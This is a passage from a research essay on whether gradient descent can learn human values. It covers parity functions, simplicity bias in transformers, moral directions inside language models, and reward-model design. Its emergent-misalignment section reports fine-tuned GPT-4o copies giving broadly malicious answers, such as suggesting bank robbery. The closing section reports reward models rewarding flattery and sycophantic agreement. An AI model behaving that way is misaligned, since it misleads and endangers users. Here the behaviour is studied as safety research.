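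Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested more directly whether complex interactions come with simpler ones. They hid different sets of words in a text and recorded how a model's output changed. Treating each word as a bit that is either visible or hidden, they wrote the output as a weighted sum of parities. Then they took each of the terms with the largest weights, removed one word from it, and checked whether the shorter term was also among those with the largest weights. It was more than 80 per cent of the time, across 20 examples of rating film reviews and 20 of matching captions to images, whereas an isolated long parity would score zero.

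However, Butler and colleagues measured the outputs of trained networks rather than the correct answers, so they could have gotten the same result even if the task also contained a parity that the networks had failed to learn.

### Noise stability

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity because it is based on changing only one part of the input at a time. They propose noise stability instead, which is based on disturbing all the parts at once. For labels of +1 and −1, noise stability is the correlation between the labels before and after the disturbance. The table gives approximate values when each bit has a 5 per cent chance of flipping.

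| Function | Average sensitivity | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 0.9 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8 | 0.7 |
| Parity of 8 bits | 8 | 0.4 |
| Parity of 20 bits | 20 | 0.1 |

The majority and the parity of eight bits have the same average sensitivity but different noise stability. Noise multiplies the contribution of each parity of k bits by 0.9^k, so a function can be stable only if short parities account for most of it.

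For several language models, Haris and colleagues used both measures to calculate an upper limit on the contribution of interactions among 15 or more tokens (words or parts of words). Noise stability gave a limit about ten times lower than the other measure did for RoBERTa, and six times lower for GPT-2. In texts of 256 tokens, only five to ten tokens had a large influence on a model's output, though every token had some. These measurements describe trained models, so the task could still contain a pattern that the models never learned.

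### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

Networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their training data even when more complex ones fit equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using only some of the 1,024 possible inputs. On the remaining inputs, the networks' answers were less sensitive than the true functions.

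Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, such as parity, almost any small change to its weights makes the function much less sensitive. Gradient descent therefore has to find a very small region of possible weights. This difficulty disappears if the network processes the bits in order and outputs the parity so far at each step. In their experiments, networks trained this way tolerated small changes to their weights even for inputs of around 300 bits.

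Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the distribution of sensitivity rather than its average in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with many inputs of sensitivity zero. A parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes the label. The function that outputs the first bit also has none, because flipping that bit always changes the output, yet transformers learn it easily at ordinary lengths. The theorem concerns what one fixed set of weights can do for arbitrarily long inputs, so it is a poor guide to which functions are hard in practice.

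In many cases, changing one detail seems to leave the moral verdict unchanged. In some Moral Machine dilemmas, for example, the majority verdict stayed the same when one character was swapped for another. A simplicity bias would help a network learn verdicts like these, but could make it miss rare exceptions.

How strong the simplicity bias should be depends on the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, adjusted it by using a training procedure to choose the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The procedure produced functions much like the standard ones for classifying images, but for predicting numbers and for data in tables, it produced functions that made the networks' outputs more complex and their predictions more accurate. Developers could therefore weaken the bias if it hindered the learning of values.

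### Networks trained on parities

Ordinary networks can learn short parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four hidden bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. For k hidden bits out of n, the number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the minimum for methods that work from averages over the data.

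In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the hidden bits had been growing steadily while accuracy was flat. If the networks had been searching at random until they found the answer by luck, some would have succeeded unusually early, but none did in a million runs.

The cause is a small difference in the gradients. For a ReLU neuron whose weights all start out equal, trained with the correlation loss, the gradient for the weight on bit i is, up to a sign, the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs for which the weighted sum is positive, counting the others as zero. With four hidden bits, y·xᵢ is a parity of three bits if bit i is hidden and of five bits if it is not. Because the weights are equal, a majority vote of the bits determines whether the sum is positive, and this vote correlates more strongly with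 shorter parities. For 31 bits, the gradient is about 0.0025 for a hidden bit and 0.0003 for any other, so the learner needs on the order of 100,000 examples to detect the difference. For ten hidden bits out of 101, the larger gradient is about 5 × 10^−8, and the learner would need on the order of 10^14 examples.

More recent experiments test how much data and training a transformer needs. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with plain fully connected networks on parities of half the input bits. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both learned a parity of 8 bits out of 16 perfectly, although they had seen at most an eighth of the possible inputs. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network also learned a parity of 11 bits out of 22, but the transformer got worse. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on new inputs for a parity of 9 bits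 out of 18. In the last column, the number of steps increases in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps | 1.25 steps per example |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not tested | 100% |

With few examples, the transformer memorized them without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples and only 10,000 steps, it did not even fit the training data. So the extra examples slowed training, and Paren has not established why. A computer could test all 48,620 ways to choose 9 bits out of 18 almost instantly.

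Paren also made some labels wrong. This affected the transformers less than the fully connected networks, but the transformers had more difficulty with longer parities. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the training settings also differed.

### Errors in the description of a case

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on examples with correct labels but some wrong input bits. This resembles people judging a case correctly when the written account of it contains mistakes. Transformers often learned the true rule when it was a majority of three or five bits. They also learned a parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, though both failed in a large share of runs.

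Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The networks usually failed to learn the rule that produced the labels, even though they came close to the best possible accuracy on faulty descriptions. Faulty descriptions tend to make a simpler rule the best predictor. Suppose an exception applies only if two conditions both hold, and the description gets each condition wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the conditions are balanced and independent, then when the description reports that both hold, the probability that they do is at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best prediction is then always "no exception", so a learner that makes it misses the exception completely. With the same errors, the reported parity of two bits is still the best predictor of the true parity, because it is right 58 per cent of the time.

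Peters and colleagues also built a case in which the true rule and a simpler one predicted the faulty data almost equally well. The transformers learned the simpler rule. Adding a penalty for insensitive answers to the loss function let them learn the true one, but only at the right strength. These effects require high error rates, which Peters and colleagues acknowledge may not occur in natural data.

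### A perfect feature that transformers miss

Paren's last experiments are the most relevant to the worry about human goals. Each input contained five weak features and one strong one, each the parity of a separate group of bits. The weak features used only two, four or six bits each and matched the label 60 per cent of the time. The strong feature used up to 14 bits and always matched the label. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 68 per cent of the time, so a network needs the strong feature to do much better.

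With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both kinds of network had trouble using the strong feature once its group had ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, the trouble began at 14 bits. Yet both had learned a parity over 16 bits in a tenth as many steps when it was the only feature. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the fully connected networks, but the transformers often did worse and still failed to learn the most complex strong features.

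The weak features may also make the strong one harder to learn by adding bits to the input, since the network is not told which bits belong together. There are 252 possible parities of 5 bits in a 10-bit input, but 658,008 once 30 more bits are added. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the weak features with random bits and checking whether the network then learns the strong one.

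In either case, a transformer can overlook a complex feature that predicts the label perfectly, much as a reward model might learn to reward long answers instead of good ones. This does not show that a transformer would overlook a complex moral consideration, because the complex feature here was a parity, and none of its parts correlated with the label.

### How to measure moral judgments

Rating film reviews is perhaps the closest to a value judgment of the tasks that Hahn and colleagues measured, and it was among the least sensitive. Judging whether someone may break a rule could be more like inference, since changing any one of several details in a story might reverse the verdict. That would not make it hard for a pretrained model, which does well on sensitive tasks if it already has the necessary features. It would be more informative to measure whether the details also affect the verdict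 on their own.

Researchers could test people's judgments against every possible parity by using a story with only a few details. For example, a story about cutting in line could have eight details that are each present or absent, such as whether the person is ill and whether the people waiting are in a hurry. This gives 256 versions. If 20 people judged each version, researchers could use the 5,120 verdicts to estimate the correlation with each of the 256 parities, with a typical error of 0.014. If people followed a parity of all eight details and made mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the correlation with that parity would be 0.8 and all the others would be close to zero. If they followed a rule with ordered exceptions, their verdicts would correlate clearly with some single details or with the constant parity.

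With 20 details there are about a million versions, but a random sample would be enough. Suppose two people judge each of 2,560 randomly chosen versions. The average product of their two verdicts estimates the sum of the squared correlations between the typical verdict and all the parities. The same data can be used to estimate the correlations with the 1,351 parities of at most three details. If the squares of these correlations added up to nearly the whole sum after correcting for sampling error, longer parities could account for little of the typical verdict. Researchers would have to repeat this separately for unusual kinds of case, because a parity that matters only in those cases could go undetected if a simple default decides the rest.

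Language models could supply verdicts much more cheaply than people, but they might miss the pattern the experiment is meant to detect. When Hahn and colleagues used an LSTM to label the inference problems, its labels gave a low sensitivity of about 0.5 for every text, because it had not learned the task. Similarly, a language model that had failed to learn a parity in people's moral verdicts would make those verdicts look simpler than they are. Language models' answers can also change with the wording of the question, though *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that this happens less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Researchers could still use a model to write the altered stories, as Hahn and colleagues did, and ask people for the verdicts.

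## Directions for good and bad inside language models

A reward model has little left to learn if it starts from a language model that already has a feature close to a moral verdict. Researchers look for such features in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. Each layer of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, computes 5,120 numbers for every token, which form a vector h. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space, and an activation's score along it is h·v, a weighted sum of the 5,120 numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that the intermediate layers of language models store features as directions.

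A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. Researchers run the model on texts with and without some property, such as truth, and fit the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label. They then test whether the model uses the direction by changing the activations h. Steering adds a multiple of v to h, while ablation removes the component of h along v, leaving h − (h·v)v. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have steered models with directions found by probing.

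However, a probe can find a direction that the model hardly uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that tells true statements from false ones in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks down the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent.

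A probe may also depend on something simpler than its name suggests. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a toxicity probe on a small model relied largely on a few early-layer features that respond to derogatory words. A "moral direction" could similarly track words common in descriptions of bad acts.

### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found an early example of such a direction in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took verbs that earlier work had rated as positive, neutral or negative, put them into questions such as "Should I lie?", and computed the direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. This direction accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation. They then scored other phrases along it and compared the scores with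 the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 234 online participants. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79.

All scores in the table run from −1 (one should not) to 1 (one should).

| Action | BERT's direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
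| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction handles some reversals, such as "killing time" and "helping a thief". It does worse where a justification matters. Adding "to defend myself" to "having a gun" raised the online participants' score from −0.4 to 0.0 but lowered BERT's from −0.4 to −0.7.

The choice of verbs also mattered. With randomly chosen verbs, the main direction correlated at most moderately with people's answers. So BERT's representations contained moral information, but Schramowski and colleagues had to supply some moral information themselves to find it.

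### Narrow training that makes a model broadly bad

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. For example, one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct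 answers did not become misaligned.

Misalignment rates vary a lot with the model and the data. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues got a model with 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data themselves, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

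To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on the original model, before any of this training. They picked the 1,000 directions that had become notably more active in the misaligned copies, steered the original model along each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made such answers less common. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Further training on 120 examples of secure code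 reduced the insecure-code copy's rate of misaligned answers to zero.

The ten directions have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona direction made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. So even in this experiment, "bad" covers several kinds of behaviour, produced by partly different directions.

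### Why the general solution wins

If every training example is a medical question, the rules "give bad answers" and "give bad answers to medical questions" fit the data equally well, so the network's existing features and simplicity bias determine which one it learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training one model on risky financial advice under 29 learning schedules. No schedule clearly produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

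The narrow rule, "answer well unless the question is medical", is a default with an exception. A network that already has a direction for bad behaviour can fit the data by using it regardless of topic, whereas the narrow rule also requires combining it with the topic. Developers should therefore expect a reward model to fail to learn an exception if its training data contain only cases in which the exception and a simpler rule give the same answer.

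Wang and colleagues got the same broad effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each answer a single score. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so this result suggests more strongly than the experiments with written examples that the network needed to learn very little.

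### Is there one direction?

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad data ended up with nearly the same misalignment direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a wider range of data. For the model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. But the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, about the same as two random directions.

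They then ablated directions in the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. If both directions had measured general badness, removing either should have lowered the rate.

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts, using activations from before the bad training. Answers tended to be less malicious the farther a prompt was from the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

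*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. The paper finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. It seems well established that some directions strongly affect bad behaviour, but not that any of them represents badness in general.

### Four components of preference training

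*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) studied ordinary training on human preferences. It compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with the version trained to follow instructions. For each of 80 pairs of answers, one preferred by people and one rejected, Chaudhury copied the activations of one layer from the trained model into the base model and measured how much this increased the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers.

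Chaudhury then kept only the four directions along which the copied activations varied most. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. He concludes that preference training works through a small subspace.

This result is more surprising the more variance those four components leave out. According to the paper's text, they account for about 15 per cent of the total variance, but its table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If they account for nearly 99 per cent, it is no surprise that they reproduce the effect. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

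Preferences could be complex even if the more striking reading is correct, because the trained model's earlier layers compute the four components from each text, and that computation can be long.

### Goodness and elephants

A reader commenting on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, the essay on evolution and motivation, cited emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are low-dimensional. The reader argued that if one or a few directions control everything from insecure code to false medical advice, a model's understanding of morality must depend on an extremely small subspace.

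Another reader objected that a model probably also has just one or a few directions for "elephant". That does not make elephants simple, since nobody could explain them to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network can already recognize elephants. Similarly, a goodness direction indicates where something falls on a scale the network has already learned, so the length of the direction's description does not show how long a description of goodness would be.

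The first reader largely accepted this but argued that the concept of goodness can't be huge, because a model with eight billion parameters stores it, along with everything else it has learned, in at most 8 gigabytes. The reader still expected fewer than ten directions to explain most of the variation in people's judgments of how good different actions are.

We can't tell from the number of directions or the size of the network whether goodness is as hard to learn as a parity. A network built by hand to compute a long parity would have a single direction for it, which a probe would find easily. But gradient descent from an ordinary starting point would have almost no chance of learning that parity.

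If a network already has a direction for some part of people's values, a reward model built on it only has to find a weighted sum of existing features, which averaging methods do well. The direction doesn't show how hard the representation was to learn. But a concept can be complicated without being hard to learn in the way a parity is. For example, a trunk, large ears and grey skin each make it more likely that an animal is an elephant, so a learner has plenty of simple correlations to start from.

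Using an autoencoder, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona direction in the model before the bad training, which suggests that it formed during pretraining. Pretraining uses gradient descent, so gradient descent was able to learn whatever this direction captures from a very large amount of text. People also explain their verdicts in that text, and these explanations may have supplied the intermediate steps. This doesn't show that gradient descent can learn the parts of people's values that the direction misses, because the direction could look the same even if pretraining had failed to learn a parity-like part.

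### Can a model read off exceptions that reverse a verdict?

The XOR of two features is true if exactly one of them is present, so it is a parity of two bits. An exception that reverses a default verdict has this form. If language models already had a direction for the XOR of any two features, a reward model could learn such an exception as easily as a single feature.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that was meant to refute this idea but ended up supporting it. The experiment used statements about the locations of cities, such as that Chicago is in Madagascar, and their negations, with half beginning "Alice:" and half "Bob:". Linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared (their XOR), although the model has no obvious use for this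 information. Other pairs of features gave similar results. A copy of the network with shuffled weights did not, so the XORs are not just a product of the network having thousands of dimensions.

A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90 per cent accuracy for each of two features but at most 75 per cent for their XOR. This is weak support, because a probe that detects whether at least one feature is present is right in three of the four combinations.

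*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Newgas trained a small network to compute AND, whether both inputs are active, for all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with only three active at a time. Each neuron learned to give every input one of two weights, about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both, B₁ only on v₁, B₂ only on v₂, and C on neither. The table shows each class's output, ignoring other inputs. The output is the weighted sum of v₁ and v₂ plus a constant of 0.05, or zero if that total is negative.

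| v₁ | v₂ | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | AND: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | XOR: (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network learned only AND, but a different weighted sum of the same neurons gives XOR. The XOR sum needs larger weights, up to 13.3 instead of 4, so it amplifies the noise from other inputs more. Newgas notes that errors grow quickly when more inputs are combined.

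A commenter on the LessWrong post used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that a network needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read every possible XOR of n features, including XORs of many features at once. The same argument shows that reading any set of N different XORs takes at least √N dimensions, if all combinations of features can occur. The table applies this bound to 100 features.

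| Features in each XOR | Number of XORs | Minimum dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 71 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 403 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 75 million | about 8,700 |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | about 23 billion |

With 5,120 dimensions, LLaMA-2-13B could not have a direction for every XOR of five out of 100 features. A default with one reversing exception may be easy to read from the model's activations, and perhaps one with two or three, but a long parity will not be available unless that particular parity was useful in training. The experiments also used mostly superficial features, such as a name or the word "not", so we can only infer that the same holds for features such as harm and consent.

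XORs already present in a model's activations could also make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a is the property the probe should detect and b is an unrelated feature, each either +1 or −1, so that the product ab represents their XOR. If b is always +1 in the training data, a and ab are identical there, and the probe may learn their sum. When b is −1, the two cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR varies only half as strongly in the activations, the probe also gives it half the weight. It then computes a + ¼ab, which still gives the right answer when b is −1. XORs did seem to be weaker in LLaMA-2-13B. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. A moral direction fitted only to ordinary cases could fail in the same way when an exception appears.

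### Testing morally subtle pairs

Schramowski and colleagues came close to a direct test with 966 pairs of short statements in which a small change makes an act right or wrong, such as shooting a gun at a paper target or at a person. BERT's direction gave the better act the higher score in 84.16 per cent of the pairs, although they had not trained it on such pairs. It is unclear how many of these successes required more than noticing particular words, since "shot" and "person" together suggest harm in most contexts.

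Newer models' moral judgments still change with details that arguably should not matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) edited accounts of personal conflicts and asked four models who was at fault. Telling a story from a different perspective reversed 21 to 27 per cent of verdicts. The study tested only the models' answers, so the reversals could come from how the models represent the case or from how they turn that representation into a verdict.

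A more decisive test would use pairs in which no single detail predicts the verdict. The summer camp's pool rule from Jin and colleagues' study could provide some. A loud jump with no splash is wrong if the rule exists to limit noise, but harmless if it exists to protect artwork from water. A silent jump with a big splash is harmless in the first case and wrong in the second. If all four versions are equally common, neither the purpose nor the kind of jump correlates with the verdict on its own, and a probe that relies on single words would be right half the time.

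Researchers could write a thousand such sets about many rules and collect people's verdicts. They would fit a moral direction to ordinary cases, such as stealing and helping, and see whether it ranks the versions correctly. They would also train a new probe on some rules and test it on the others, because a probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labels on a few thousand examples. Finally, they would ablate each direction to check whether the model's own verdicts depend on it.

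If the direction from ordinary cases worked, the model would already have a feature that combines purpose and act, something like "defeats the point of the rule", and a reward model could use it without seeing any exceptions. If only the new probe worked, the reward model would need labelled exceptions, but perhaps not many. If people agreed on the verdicts but neither worked at any layer, the reward model might have to learn the missing feature itself, with no help from correlations between single details and the verdicts.

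## What either answer means for reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person marks the better answer in each pair, and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, describe the standard design. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features, and a final layer, the head, computes the score r as a weighted sum of them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, converts the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

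P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = r(A) − r(B).

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 3, the loss is 0.05 if the person chose the higher-scoring option and 3.05 if not.

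### Why comparisons inherit the limits of averages

Let y be +1 if the person prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, and let g be the rate at which s changes with one particular weight. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight on one pair is then

(P − ½)·g − ½·y·g.

As with the squared loss, people's choices affect the gradient only through the average of y·g. This average is a correlation query, so the lower bounds for noisy or large-batch gradient descent also apply to reward models. Here the candidates are the preferences that are still plausible given the pretrained weights.

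The bound still applies when people compare answers instead of giving a verdict on each one. Suppose a parity of an answer's features determines whether it is good or bad, and people compare randomly chosen good answers with randomly chosen bad ones. Since s is the difference between two scores, g is also a difference, h(A) − h(B), for some function h of a single answer. The average of y·g is then twice the correlation between h and the verdict on single answers, so if that correlation is zero, g is also uncorrelated with the result of the comparison.

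People also disagree, which makes the labels noisy. If 75 per cent of labels match the majority's view, every correlation with that view is halved, and a learner needs about four times as many pairs to detect it. For preferences made of simple parts, the noise only means collecting more data, but for parity-like ones the task becomes learning parity with noise.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60 per cent of annotators preferring direct answers and 40 per cent preferring answers with careful caveats. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the direct answer 0.4 higher, and a system trained to maximize the score will always be direct. A well-fitted model gives a large gap where people agree and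 none where they are evenly split, so Gârbacea's claim that such a model cannot distinguish agreement from an even split seems too strong. But a gap near zero can also mean that the model has not learned something on which everyone agrees.

### If preferences consist of simple parts

If the parts of people's preferences correlate with features that a language model already has, training a small head should be enough to learn most of them. Luo and colleagues tested a simpler method that didn't require training a head. They took 550,000 pairs of answers, subtracted the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one, and found the principal components, which are the directions along which these differences varied most. They used each component as a head. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the first component ranked 73.5 per cent of pairs correctly for a model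 with two billion parameters, compared with 73.3 per cent for a head trained on the same data. For a model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 86.9 and 86.2 per cent.

This is striking because principal components hardly depend on which answer people preferred. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but the calculation multiplies each difference by itself, so the sign matters only when the average is subtracted. So the main way two answers differed inside these networks was close to the way people judged them. However, both networks were already reward models, so earlier preference training had probably arranged their features this way.

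Luo and colleagues also looked for components that predict particular kinds of preference. In the smaller model, the trained head was right in only 50.6 per cent of user-friendliness comparisons, while one component was right in 79.8 per cent. They picked the best of 100 components on the test data, which inflates the result. With about 84 comparisons, the best of 100 random directions, each tried with both signs, would reach about 65 per cent by chance. The component scored well above that, so the network probably had a useful feature that the head did not use.

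Image models give a cleaner comparison between a small head and full training. *DiT-Reward* (2026) freezes an image generator with 8.1 billion parameters that had not been trained as a reward model, then trains a head with about ten million parameters to predict which image people prefer.

| Test | Head only | Full training | Share of the improvement over chance that the head achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
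| ImageReward | 57.5% | 67.0% | 44% |
| PickScore | 60.9% | 66.7% | 65% |
| HPDv2 | 78.0% | 85.6% | 79% |
| HPDv3 | 72.3% | 77.6% | 81% |

On three of the four tests, most of what the fully trained model could predict was already within reach of the head.

Some of the parts also have names that people recognize. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options, group the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, and score the options on each dimension. One dimension for moral dilemmas runs from public to private actions. They found a direction for each dimension in the features of another model, which they left unchanged. In an experiment with 450 people, a preference model restricted to these directions predicted new choices in moral dilemmas better than one restricted to random directions.

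The named dimensions cover only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, about half of what the same number of principal components would cover. For answers written by language models, they cover 6 per cent. Much of the remaining variation may be unrelated to people's preferences, so these figures don't estimate how much of those preferences the dimensions explain.

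Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained linear probes on the features of reward models to predict ratings of six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. Each task has an easy version with two classes and a hard one with three. For one of the best models, accuracy on correctness fell from 72.6 per cent in the easy version to 51.5 per cent in the hard one. Guessing among equally common classes would give 50 and 33 per cent, so the probe achieved 45 and then 27 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. Accuracy on harmlessness fell only from 90.9 to 87.3 per cent. Not all the high scores are informative, though. Five models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, which could happen if their probes always chose the more common class.

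The most direct evidence about morality comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which tested five widely used reward models on existing collections of moral judgments. In one collection, the models had to score an action that follows a social norm above one that breaks it, without being told the norm, and did so in 88 to 95 per cent of pairs. In another test, they compared reasonable and unreasonable excuses in the same situation, which is close to judging exceptions, and were right in 86 to 94 per cent. Both collections date from 2021, so the models may have seen some of the material in pretraining. But, as the easy answer predicts, none of these models had to find the relevant distinctions from its preference data alone.

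### Shortcuts

A gradient responds to any feature that correlates with people's choices, even if it isn't a reason for those choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a popular training set. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had preferred it 65.5 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.31. When only one used technical jargon, they had preferred it 54.4 per cent of the time, a correlation of about 0.09. A few thousand pairs are enough to detect either correlation.

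To see how much reward models rely on such features, they rewrote answers to be longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or more filled with jargon, while trying to keep the rest the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, and they did so in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The exception was structure, which people liked about as much as the models did.

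Part of the 39.4 per cent reflects noise in the human labels. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of giving the typical verdict, the majority verdict of three people matches it only 78 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would disagree with the majority in 22 per cent of cases. Disagreement on jargon and vagueness is above 50 per cent, which is too large to explain this way.

Agreeing with the user is another shortcut. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions.

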